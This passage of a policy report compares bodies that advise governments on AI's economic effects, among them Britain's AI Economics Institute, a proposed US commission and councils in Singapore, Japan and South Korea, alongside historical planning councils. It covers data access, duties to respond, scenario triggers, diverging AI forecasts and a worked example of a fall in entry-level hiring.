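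If the institute found in 2028 that AI had pushed 200,000 people out of office jobs, just as the Treasury was cutting the training budget, it could share the finding only on an internal dashboard. The finding might still change a decision there, but MPs and unions would not know about it. A separate public body would have to publish it or explain the gap in its work. Confidential advice can be franker, though, and ministers may trust it more. The government could keep those benefits and still inform the public by letting the institute advise in private while requiring it to publish all its regular data and scenarios.

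The Treasury's position as a parent of the institute also complicates the institute's relationship with the official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). If the institute publishes a scenario with much faster growth than the OBR expects, a Chancellor who is short of money will be tempted to quote it. The prospectus lists the Bank of England, the government's science office and the AI Security Institute as partners in scenario work, but not the OBR.

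The American bill exempts the commission from the law that makes most federal advisory committees meet in public and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The second exemption may change little, since that Act does not cover Congress and the commission would belong to the legislative branch. Under the bill, outsiders could not demand the commission's drafts, minutes or evidence. Members could bargain more freely, and companies might hand over more, but outsiders could not check a company's claims the way they can in an Australian inquiry.

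The bill would require the interim report to be public. The final report would have to go only to committees of Congress and four departments, though the bill permits the commission to distribute it more widely.

### Access to data

Britain's Economics Institute depends on companies' goodwill for information about how they use AI. It has two kinds of agreement with them, both voluntary.

One is a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each company can see which tasks people give its own AI systems, but not the others'. The companies promised close collaboration and agreed to share insights about how people use AI in Britain, "building on data and analysis already published". The government was to form a working group with them by the end of June 2026. The statement does not commit any company to handing over a particular data set, and it sets no penalty for ending cooperation.

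The other is a pledge by companies that use AI, such as BT, Accenture and EDF. The founding paper counted more than 20 of them, while the UK government's launch announcement, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, claimed more than 30. Under the government's *AI Adoption Insights Agreement*, the signatories will share aggregated data, which may include examples of how they use AI, support staff and redesign their work. They promised to review progress after six months, around December 2026.

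The companies that sign the pledge may not be typical. Suppose they employ 5% of all workers and cut their junior hiring by 5%, while other companies cut theirs by 15%. Junior hiring would fall by about 14.5% overall, but the institute's sample would show a fall of only 5%. Companies that treat their staff well have more reason to sign, so the sample would probably make AI look less harmful to workers than it is.

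Tax records could correct this, because they cover every employer. The institute is exploring with the tax authority and the national statistics office what data they could make available. It would need to link payroll records, which show who was hired, with the companies' figures on who used AI, because neither source covers both. Aggregated data may not be detailed enough for that. It can show that a bank uses AI widely, but not whether the departments that use it most have stopped hiring beginners.

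The proposed American commission could subpoena witnesses and documents, and anyone who refused would face the same criminal penalties as someone who defies Congress. Both co-chairs would have to sign each subpoena, so neither party could issue one alone. None of the other advisory or research bodies has a similar power. An AI company could decline a request from Simon Johnson, but if the commission subpoenaed its usage records, the company would have to produce them or fight the demand in court.

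The power, however, would last only as long as the commission. One set of usage records from 2027 would show who was using AI that year, while tracking hiring over time would require the same records every year. The SCSP–Nvidia task force proposed a permanent data partnership between government, states, businesses and schools, led by the Labor Department and run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some legal obligation would make participation easier to secure, but the task force did not emphasise this.

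Even simple measures need this kind of continuity. Among the figures EconoTimes compared, one survey estimate from May 2026 was that about 45% of American workers used generative AI, for a total of 6.3% of all working hours. An August update put the shares at 40.5% and 5.3%. A commission working from one survey could not tell whether use had fallen or the surveys had varied.

### Must anyone answer?

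Canada's council will advise a prime minister who has not promised a formal reply. Britain's institute advises departments from the inside, so there is little reason to expect a public reply. South Korea has gone further than most countries. When its presidential committee recommends that an agency change its rules, the agency must draw up a plan to do so. But the president chairs the committee, so the recommendation works more as an instruction from above than as an outside check.

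The American bill contains a modest duty to respond, under which the secretaries of the Treasury, commerce, labour and education would each have to send Congress an assessment of the final report within 60 days. Separate assessments are sensible, since a joint one would let departments hide their disagreements. The commission would not dissolve until 120 days after the report, so it would have about two months to answer criticism. The 1960s commission dissolved after thirty days, and nobody had to respond to its report.

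But most of the recommendations would be addressed to Congress, which would not have to debate them. Congress bound itself more tightly when it wanted to close military bases. It let a commission draw up a list that took effect unless both chambers voted to reject the whole list. That worked because closing bases needed one list of places. Legislators would be much less willing to let a commission rewrite unemployment insurance or taxes this way.

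### Timetables and results

If Congress enacted the bill on 1 February 2027, the leaders would have to appoint the members by 18 March, and the commission would have to meet by 2 April. The interim report would be due seven months after enactment, on 1 September, and the final report thirteen months after enactment, on 1 March 2028. The departments would respond by the end of April, and the commission would close at the end of June.

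The interim report would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the roughly 1,000 industries at the finest level of the official classification. That makes about 2,000 forecasts within five months of the first meeting. The commission would also have to state its confidence in them, which would probably be low. Federal statisticians would have to do most of the work, as they did for the 1960s commission. The report would also have to estimate federal revenue over the same periods and comment on whether AI was likely to raise or lower it.

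A few good scenarios would probably be more useful to Congress than a forecast that employment in one branch of printing will fall by 3%, which would be little help in deciding what to do if AI spreads twice as fast as expected. The final report would also have to cover education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and competitiveness. The bill lists ten further subjects, from self-driving vehicles to data centres' electricity use, but not the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

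Most results so far are plans and appointments. Japan's cabinet has a basic plan, South Korea's committee has a list of tasks, and Singapore revised its national strategy in May 2026 around ten priorities. The missions are meant to follow from these. Britain's Taskforce has filled its senior posts, but the Budget money for AI came through the Treasury, and it is unclear how much the Taskforce shaped the package.

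Western's November answer on how the British government was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs cited no findings from the Economics Institute. The institute was less than six months old, so this does not indicate failure, but ministers did not yet have findings from it to cite. Canada's council was then two months old.

The SCSP–Nvidia task force's final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026. It has 19 recommendations for government, employers, schools and others to design or put into practice within one to two years. They include paid residencies for beginners, changes to unemployment insurance, help for workers whom AI displaces, and training savings accounts that workers can keep when they change jobs. The task force found no mass unemployment from AI in current data and thought the evidence on hiring was mixed, which broadly agrees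 with Brynjolfsson and colleagues. None of its proposals is law, and no government has promised money for them.

The AEI–Urban commission expects to spend about a year preparing "policy playbooks" for several possible futures, which it hopes will influence the next presidential candidates' platforms. As a private body, it can choose when to publish, whereas an official commission reports when its statute requires. However, nobody in government has to read the playbooks, and candidates can adopt only the parts they like.

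### The bodies compared

The coordination bodies differ mainly in their legal basis and in who belongs to them.

| Question | Singapore's National AI Council | Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee | Britain's AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Act of 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government decision |
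| Appointment and dismissal | Prime minister chairs it | Prime minister heads it, and ministers belong by virtue of their posts | President chairs it and appoints the outside members | Prime minister chooses the chair and the AI minister |
| Funding | State budget | State budget | State budget | State budget |
| Choice of questions | National AI strategy and sector missions | Basic plan that the cabinet adopts | National plans and the president's priorities | Prime minister's AI agenda |
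| Members | Led by the prime minister | The whole cabinet | Ministers and outside experts | AI minister, outside chair and civil servants |
| Powers | Prime minister's authority over ministries | Can ask public bodies for information and cooperation | Decides on plans and recommends changes | Directs the AI strategy across government |
| Duty to respond | None needed, since the prime minister takes part in the decisions | None needed, since ministers take the decisions themselves | Agencies must plan how to carry out recommended changes | None |

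The others study, advise or do both, and only the American bill would give one of them legal powers.

| Question | Britain's AI Economics Institute | Canada's National Council on AI | Economy of the Future Commission (bill) | AEI–Urban commission | SCSP–Nvidia task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Studies | Advises | Would study and advise | Studies and advises | Studied and advised |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Prime minister's decision | Act, if passed | Private | Private |
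| Appointment and dismissal | Government appointed the chair | Prime minister chose the members | Congressional leaders of both parties | Host institutes | SCSP and Nvidia |
| Funding | Treasury, with £23 million added in 2026 | State budget | $5.25 million for its whole life | Donations, including from companies | Private, with Nvidia as a partner |
| Choice of questions | Shaped by government priorities | Prime minister's mandate | Set by law | Its own | Its own |
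| Members | Economists, analysts and civil servants | Researchers, executives, investors and former officials | Four legislators, six outsiders and four non-voting officials | Business, labour, academia and government | Bipartisan |
| Powers | None, and companies share data voluntarily | None | Subpoenas, with both co-chairs' signatures | None | None |
| Duty to respond | None | None | Four departments assess the report within 60 days | None | None |

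## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to AI

None of the twelve older bodies clearly did well on influence, independence and foresight at the same time.

| Body | Influence | Independence | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's planning commissariat, 1946 to the 1960s | Strong on investment while firms needed public money, then weaker | Low, since it served the head of government | Got total growth about right and its sources wrong |
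| Japan's MITI | Strong on where investment went, unproven on productivity | Low, as a ministry | Right about memory chips, wrong about car makers and the form AI would take |
| Britain's National Economic Development Council | Weak once ministers decided matters elsewhere | Low, since ministers sat on it and could end it | Little of its own after it lost its planners in 1964 |
| Dutch Social and Economic Council | Strong when unanimous | High towards ministers, low towards employers and unions | Few forecasts, but asked for studies of sudden job losses from AI |
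| US automation commission | Weak, and later laws owed it little | High, for about a year | Very accurate on types of job, but missed the productivity slowdown |
| Australia's Productivity Commission and its predecessors | Strong on tariffs, weak on subsidies | High, though the treasurer chooses the inquiries | Counted the costs of protection years before governments cut it |
| New Zealand's Productivity Commission | High acceptance rates | High on paper, until a new coalition closed it | Few forecasts to test |
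| Dutch planning bureau | Strong on manifestos and coalition talks | High in practice, with little protection in law | Its models miss slow benefits such as better teaching |
| US Congressional Budget Office | Strong on the wording of bills | High, and both parties use it | Mixed, with a large error on health insurance |
| Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility | Strong on budgets | High | Too optimistic about productivity for years |
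| Hungary's first fiscal council | Weak | High on paper, until parliament cut its funding | Closed too soon to judge |
| Britain's Climate Change Committee | Strong on targets, weaker on delivery | High, though the Conservatives promise repeal | Warned early that plans fell short |

These ratings are rough judgements, and they flatter advisory bodies in general, because councils that achieved nothing tend to leave few records.

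### Influence and independence

The French planners and MITI changed what firms did, but neither could publicly contradict the government it belonged to. The forecasters have gained influence without giving up independence. Members of Congress redraft bills to suit the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) because both parties trust its figures. Dutch parties use the planning bureau's numbers because no coalition partner controls them, and investors noticed when a British Chancellor went without a forecast.

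Whether independence adds to a body's influence seems to depend on who uses its work. It helps when people outside the government need honest figures. If the minister is the only important reader, every critical paper reduces goodwill, as New Zealand's Planning Council found with the Treasury. Anyone designing a new body should therefore ask who besides the minister would need its findings.

That audience is less obvious for AI's effect on jobs. Investors care about government borrowing, not about whether 22-year-olds find work, and unions mostly represent people who already have jobs. A new body might have to create its own audience, for example by publishing hiring figures for each town and occupation that colleges, local newspapers and MPs could use.

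A coordination body has a harder problem, because it needs ministers' trust to get departments to act together. Ireland addressed this by having one council agree on the analysis and a separate body negotiate and monitor agreements. Britain's Taskforce and AI Economics Institute divide the work in a similar way, but the institute has no guaranteed right to publish, so its analysis can stay private when it conflicts with what the Taskforce is doing.

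### Speed, secrecy and money

Only part of this record applies to AI, because AI changes faster than an inquiry can report, a few firms hold the key facts and do not rely on the state for capital, and expert forecasts differ by decades.

A French plan took at least three years to prepare, and the Dutch cabinet published its answer on AI almost three years after asking for advice. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that the best AI system can complete at least 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes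 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the published figure had risen by about 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If the pace has doubled, a twelve-month inquiry followed by a five-month wait for the government's reply would span as much progress as almost three years did before.

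AI's effects on jobs probably appear more slowly, because firms take time to reorganise their work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used monthly American survey data up to August 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A yearly report may therefore be quick enough for tracking graduate unemployment, but much too slow for the dangers of a new model.

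Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for steel or cars. French planners learned about industry from managers who wanted credit, and Australian inquiries let a carmaker's suppliers and rivals challenge its figures. Outsiders cannot do that for an AI model that only its developer's staff have used. METR got closer than most outsiders, but on terms that favoured Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers, but readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

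The public account also differed in emphasis from the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under twice the earlier speed. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a minister who relied on it would have known less than Anthropic did about how close the figure was to two.

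Governments have little financial leverage over these firms, which do not need state funds as French steelmakers once did. Prabhakar and colleagues cite 2024 private investment in AI of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Supplying a tenth of the American total would have cost a government about $11 billion that year, nearly twice what the Japanese government gave the chip maker Rapidus in the three years to April 2024. Most governments would also be offering that money to companies based abroad.

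Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms. MITI used a similar method, but it also controlled import permits, which gave firms a reason to follow its guidance. Governments still control some things that AI companies need, including sites and grid connections for data centres. They are also large customers, and procurement rules can make a safety test a condition of selling to the state. Countries with large markets can use these powers more easily than countries with small ones, which may get the newest systems later if they impose such conditions.

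### Forecasts that differ by decades

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work. They also expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

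In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given very different answers. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

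Differences in definition do not explain the gap. The panel's milestone was a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human work. The AI Futures milestone requires at least as much ability, yet AI Futures expects it more than twenty years sooner. The panel's cost limit and its requirement that most panellists agree the system exists might account for a few years of the difference.

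Timing matters more, because the panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic, the most important single reason for the AI Futures revision. But the project's forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They later derived a 1.7-times speedup in progress from METR's study, but in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November.

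Each group has made errors that favour the other's view. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the project's well-known scenario of rapid progress, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The panel underestimated the length of tasks that AI could complete. Even so, its experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture.

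A government that averaged the two dates would plan for about 2038. A reform of unemployment insurance timed for 2036 would then be nine years late if AI Futures is right and fourteen years early if the panel's median is right.

### Scenarios with agreed triggers

Scenario planning lets a government prepare without settling which forecast is best. A planning body writes a few distinct accounts of the coming years and works out what the government would need in each. Some measures are useful in all of them, such as better hiring data or a benefits system that can process a sudden rise in claims, so the government can adopt them immediately. Others make sense in only one, such as a tax reform to replace lost revenue from wages. Officials draft those and agree in advance what evidence would bring them into force. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings,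 groups policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and a planning body could use these categories to choose measures for each account.

Good triggers are results that would change the minds of people who disagree now. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how fast they would expect progress to become, and how society would be affected, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. Suppose sceptics see a 5% chance of mass job losses within five years and pessimists see 60%. If both would say 70% once AI could finish month-long office projects unaided, they can agree now on what to do at that point without first settling their disagreement.

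Economic policy already uses some triggers. Under a 1970 American law, states pay unemployment benefits for longer once the share of insured workers claiming them reaches a set level. Britain's Budget Responsibility Act lets the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publish a forecast without being asked if ministers announce large measures without one. The American trigger can misfire because it also requires the claims rate to be well above its level in the previous two years, so the extra weeks can stop while unemployment is high but no longer rising.

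Chance can also set off a trigger. Suppose monthly entry-level hiring varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 5%, and the trigger is a fall to 10% below trend. Chance alone would produce a fall that large in about 2.3% of months. Over twelve independent months, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 24%. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts that probability to about 0.6% but delays the response by a month. In real hiring data, one bad month tends to follow another, so the false alarm rate under the two-month rule would be higher.

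The choice of base year can decide whether a trigger operates at all. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with each of the previous four years because the pandemic had distorted the labour market too much for any single base year to be reliable. A government that measured a fall from the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 would see a crisis sooner than one that measured from 2019.

People who have to act on a trigger also have reasons to explain it away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a case ought not to count, because they should expect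 to rationalise when hurrying to release a product. A finance minister would face a similar temptation if a trigger committed the government to spend £1 billion in a bad year. It would help if statisticians, rather than the treasury, measured the trigger. Ministers would also find it easier to accept a trigger that obliged them to publish a plan than one that released money automatically.

A plan can also go unused because the people who wrote it have no part in carrying it out. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) cites research that attributes the weak effect of many foresight exercises to this separation and to the mismatch between long horizons and short political cycles. France's recent exercise for 2035 and 2050 had both weaknesses. The labour ministry is more likely to use a plan for mass redundancies if its own officials have drafted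 it and tested the computer system that would make the payments. Even then, triggers detect only developments that somebody thought to measure.

### The design features under these conditions

**Legal basis.** Australia's commission was hard to abolish because governments often lacked the votes to repeal its statute, whereas a British Chancellor ended the National Economic Development Council with an announcement. But statutes did not protect New Zealand's commission or Hungary's fiscal council, and French planning bodies have lasted for decades on decrees. A statute is still worthwhile for an AI body, mainly to secure rights that a new minister might otherwise withdraw, such as access to data and the right to publish. It should not define the body's topics too narrowly, since a list written in early 2022 would probably have left out chatbots.

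The CBO and OBR gained some protection because no single minister controls the appointment and dismissal of their leaders. Nine-year terms did not protect Hungary's council. Many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Thomas Watson could recuse himself from the automation commission's advice on computers, but someone with a stake in an AI company might have to recuse themselves from almost everything. Banning all of them would leave too little expertise. It would be better to let them give evidence and serve as technical staff for fixed periods, with their interests published, and leave the voting to members without such interests.

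**Funding.** Frozen or cut budgets weakened New Zealand's commission and crippled Hungary's council, while a levy on firms paid for the Dutch council for most of its history. Funding matters more for an AI body because testing advanced systems takes expensive computing power and engineers. A compulsory levy on large AI providers would be safer than sponsorship, since a company could not stop paying after a critical report. Parliament could still cut the levy, and a small country might struggle to collect much from foreign firms.

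**Choice of questions.** Australia's experience supports letting ministers commission inquiries, because they are then more likely to use the findings. But its AI inquiry gave little attention to incomes because the treasurer had asked about productivity. Because AI can change greatly during a single inquiry, waiting for a minister to notice a problem is risky. The law could require the body to report each year on hiring, wages, tax receipts and the abilities of AI systems, and let it publish urgent findings at any time. Ministers could still commission inquiries, but they could not prevent the body from examining those subjects.

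**Membership.** Seats for employers and unions helped get the advice of Dutch and Irish councils into collective and national agreements. They also protected insiders in the Dutch disability scheme, and Australian manufacturers and unions would probably have used such seats to defend tariffs. Reserving seats for these groups carries over less well to AI, because the people it affects first may never have had a job or joined a union, and the companies that build the systems often belong to no national employers' federation. The Irish practice of shared analysis followed by bargaining is more useful than a single council that does both.

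**Powers.** French and Japanese officials got much of their influence from controlling credit and import permits, and that influence faded as firms came to need the credit and permits less. Fiscal councils had influence without any such powers. Since AI companies do not depend on state finance, the power to obtain information would be more useful, whether through subpoenas, as in the American bill, or a legal duty to report AI use by occupation. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant. A body that could compel companies to hand over the same files would still need staff able to interpret them.

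**Duty to respond.** Britain's Climate Change Committee gets a reply every October, while the Dutch council waited 17 months for one on AI. Ministers can answer the climate committee and then do little, and the CBO has great influence with no right to a reply. Even so, a deadline suits AI well, because responding to advice can take longer than writing it. The 60 days in the American bill would be feasible for a single urgent finding, but probably too short for a considered answer to a long report.

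### If entry-level hiring fell sharply

Entry-level hiring may already be falling in some places. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo co-founded. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The researchers thought high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also have contributed.

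Other figures conflict. According to Prism Agenda, a Korean site, the Bank of Korea found that young people lost 285,000 jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. The site also cites a New York Fed study that found American job postings in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT appeared. A government would probably have to act on evidence this mixed.

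Suppose a country's employers hired 400,000 beginners one year and 320,000 the next, a 20% fall, and the figures arrive in January. Three kinds of body might respond as follows.

| Month | Council that the head of government chairs | Independent institute | Advisory body with a duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Calls in the finance, education and labour ministers | Checks the fall against payroll records and earlier slumps | Opens an urgent inquiry |
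| February | Agrees to pay £3,000 for each beginner hired | Publishes an estimate of how much of the fall is in jobs exposed to AI | Hears employers, colleges and young jobseekers |
| March | Announces the payment | Publishes its estimate of what the payment will achieve | Publishes draft advice |
| May | Payments begin | Collects hiring data from firms that claim | Delivers final advice |
| July | Moves on to other subjects | Compares new graduates with those of earlier summers | Receives each department's reply |
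| Next January | Reviews its own scheme | Publishes an evaluation | Reports on what departments did |

The council would be the fastest because its chair can settle the argument over who pays. A head of government can also reach employers directly. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, warned that AI might break the "bottom rung" of the career ladder (CNA, *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder*, 2026). He asked firms to mentor junior staff (Devaraj, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, 2026). On the same day the president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, urged governments to give firms incentives to hire graduates (Tham, *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads*, 2026).

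Speed can be expensive, however. If the £3,000 payment raises hiring from 320,000 to 340,000 beginners, the government pays £1.02 billion for all 340,000, or £51,000 for each of the 20,000 extra jobs. If it pays only for hires above 80% of each firm's total for the previous year, and every firm is in the same position, it pays for 20,000 people at a cost of £60 million. Real firms differ, and those that were growing anyway would also claim, so the true cost of the second design would lie somewhere between the two totals. The council could choose this cheaper design in February, but only if someone had already obtained hiring records for individual firms.

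The institute would be the most likely to notice that problem. It could also ask whether the jobs are likely to come back. If high interest rates caused the fall, a temporary payment would help firms keep hiring until rates came down. If AI now does the work, the payment would support jobs that disappear when it ends, and the money might be better spent on work placements or different courses. In February, though, the institute might have to say that it cannot yet tell, and ministers who did not want to spend could quote that as a reason to wait.

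Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent American graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in other months. An institute that reported in spring would miss the months when most graduates start looking for work, and one that compared July with March would mistake the seasonal rise for a crisis every year. Official unemployment figures also leave out graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, though Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in 2026 on this measure either.

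The advisory body would be too slow to shape the first payment. It would contribute most in July, when the education department would have to explain why colleges were still expanding courses for the jobs that had disappeared. The reply might be evasive, but an MP could quote it the following year. Employers and unions could take some steps in the meantime. In August 2026 the youth wing of Singapore's union federation raised the intake for its starter scholarships to 150, according to CNA's *NTUC ramping up early career support for graduating youths amid AI shifts* (2026). A fall of 80,000 hires would need a much larger response.

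The council could also announce in March that the payment would end in September unless the institute's July figures supported it. The council could still act quickly, and ministers would have to publicly explain any decision to continue the payment without that support.

### The case against a new body

Extending existing bodies is the most practical alternative. Official forecasters and productivity commissions already have models, staff and a trusted reputation. A parliament could ask its fiscal council for yearly scenarios of AI's effect on tax receipts, or tell its statistics office to link payroll records with AI use, much sooner than a new organisation could hire people for the work. This is probably the best choice for public finances and labour statistics. It is weaker for safety, because few fiscal economists could evaluate an advanced model, and for problems that cross several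 mandates. A forecaster that began advising on training or benefits might also lose the trust that makes its budget figures useful.

Others would leave the work to ministries, which have the money, the legal powers and a minister whom parliament can question. Britain already relies largely on existing regulators for AI. Ministries can also answer quickly. When Catherine Fookes asked on 24 November 2026 how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, the department replied six days later, according to UK Parliament. No council in the historical cases got an answer that fast. But the department mainly listed programmes and did not say how far these jobs would have to decline before the government did more. This system is enough when responsibility is clear and the problem belongs to one department. In the hiring example, though, the education, labour and finance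 ministries could each give a reasonable answer while nobody decided between a payment to employers and a change in college courses.

The case against creating a new body starts with the weak evidence of harm. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, and the automation commission of the 1960s expected ordinary demand policy to absorb most displaced workers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, also puts full employment first, according to Irwin and Brown, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Governments already have finance ministries and central banks to manage demand, and a new council could give ministers an excuse to postpone that spending.

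Like the automation commission's reasoning, that argument holds only if firms respond to higher demand mainly by hiring people rather than buying more computing. Officials would need to find out early which was happening, and finding out would cost relatively little. A body that costs £10 million a year breaks even if each year it has a one-in-twenty chance of saving a tenth of a £2 billion programme. A badly designed body could still do more harm than this calculation allows for, particularly if ministers used its unfinished inquiry as a reason to wait.
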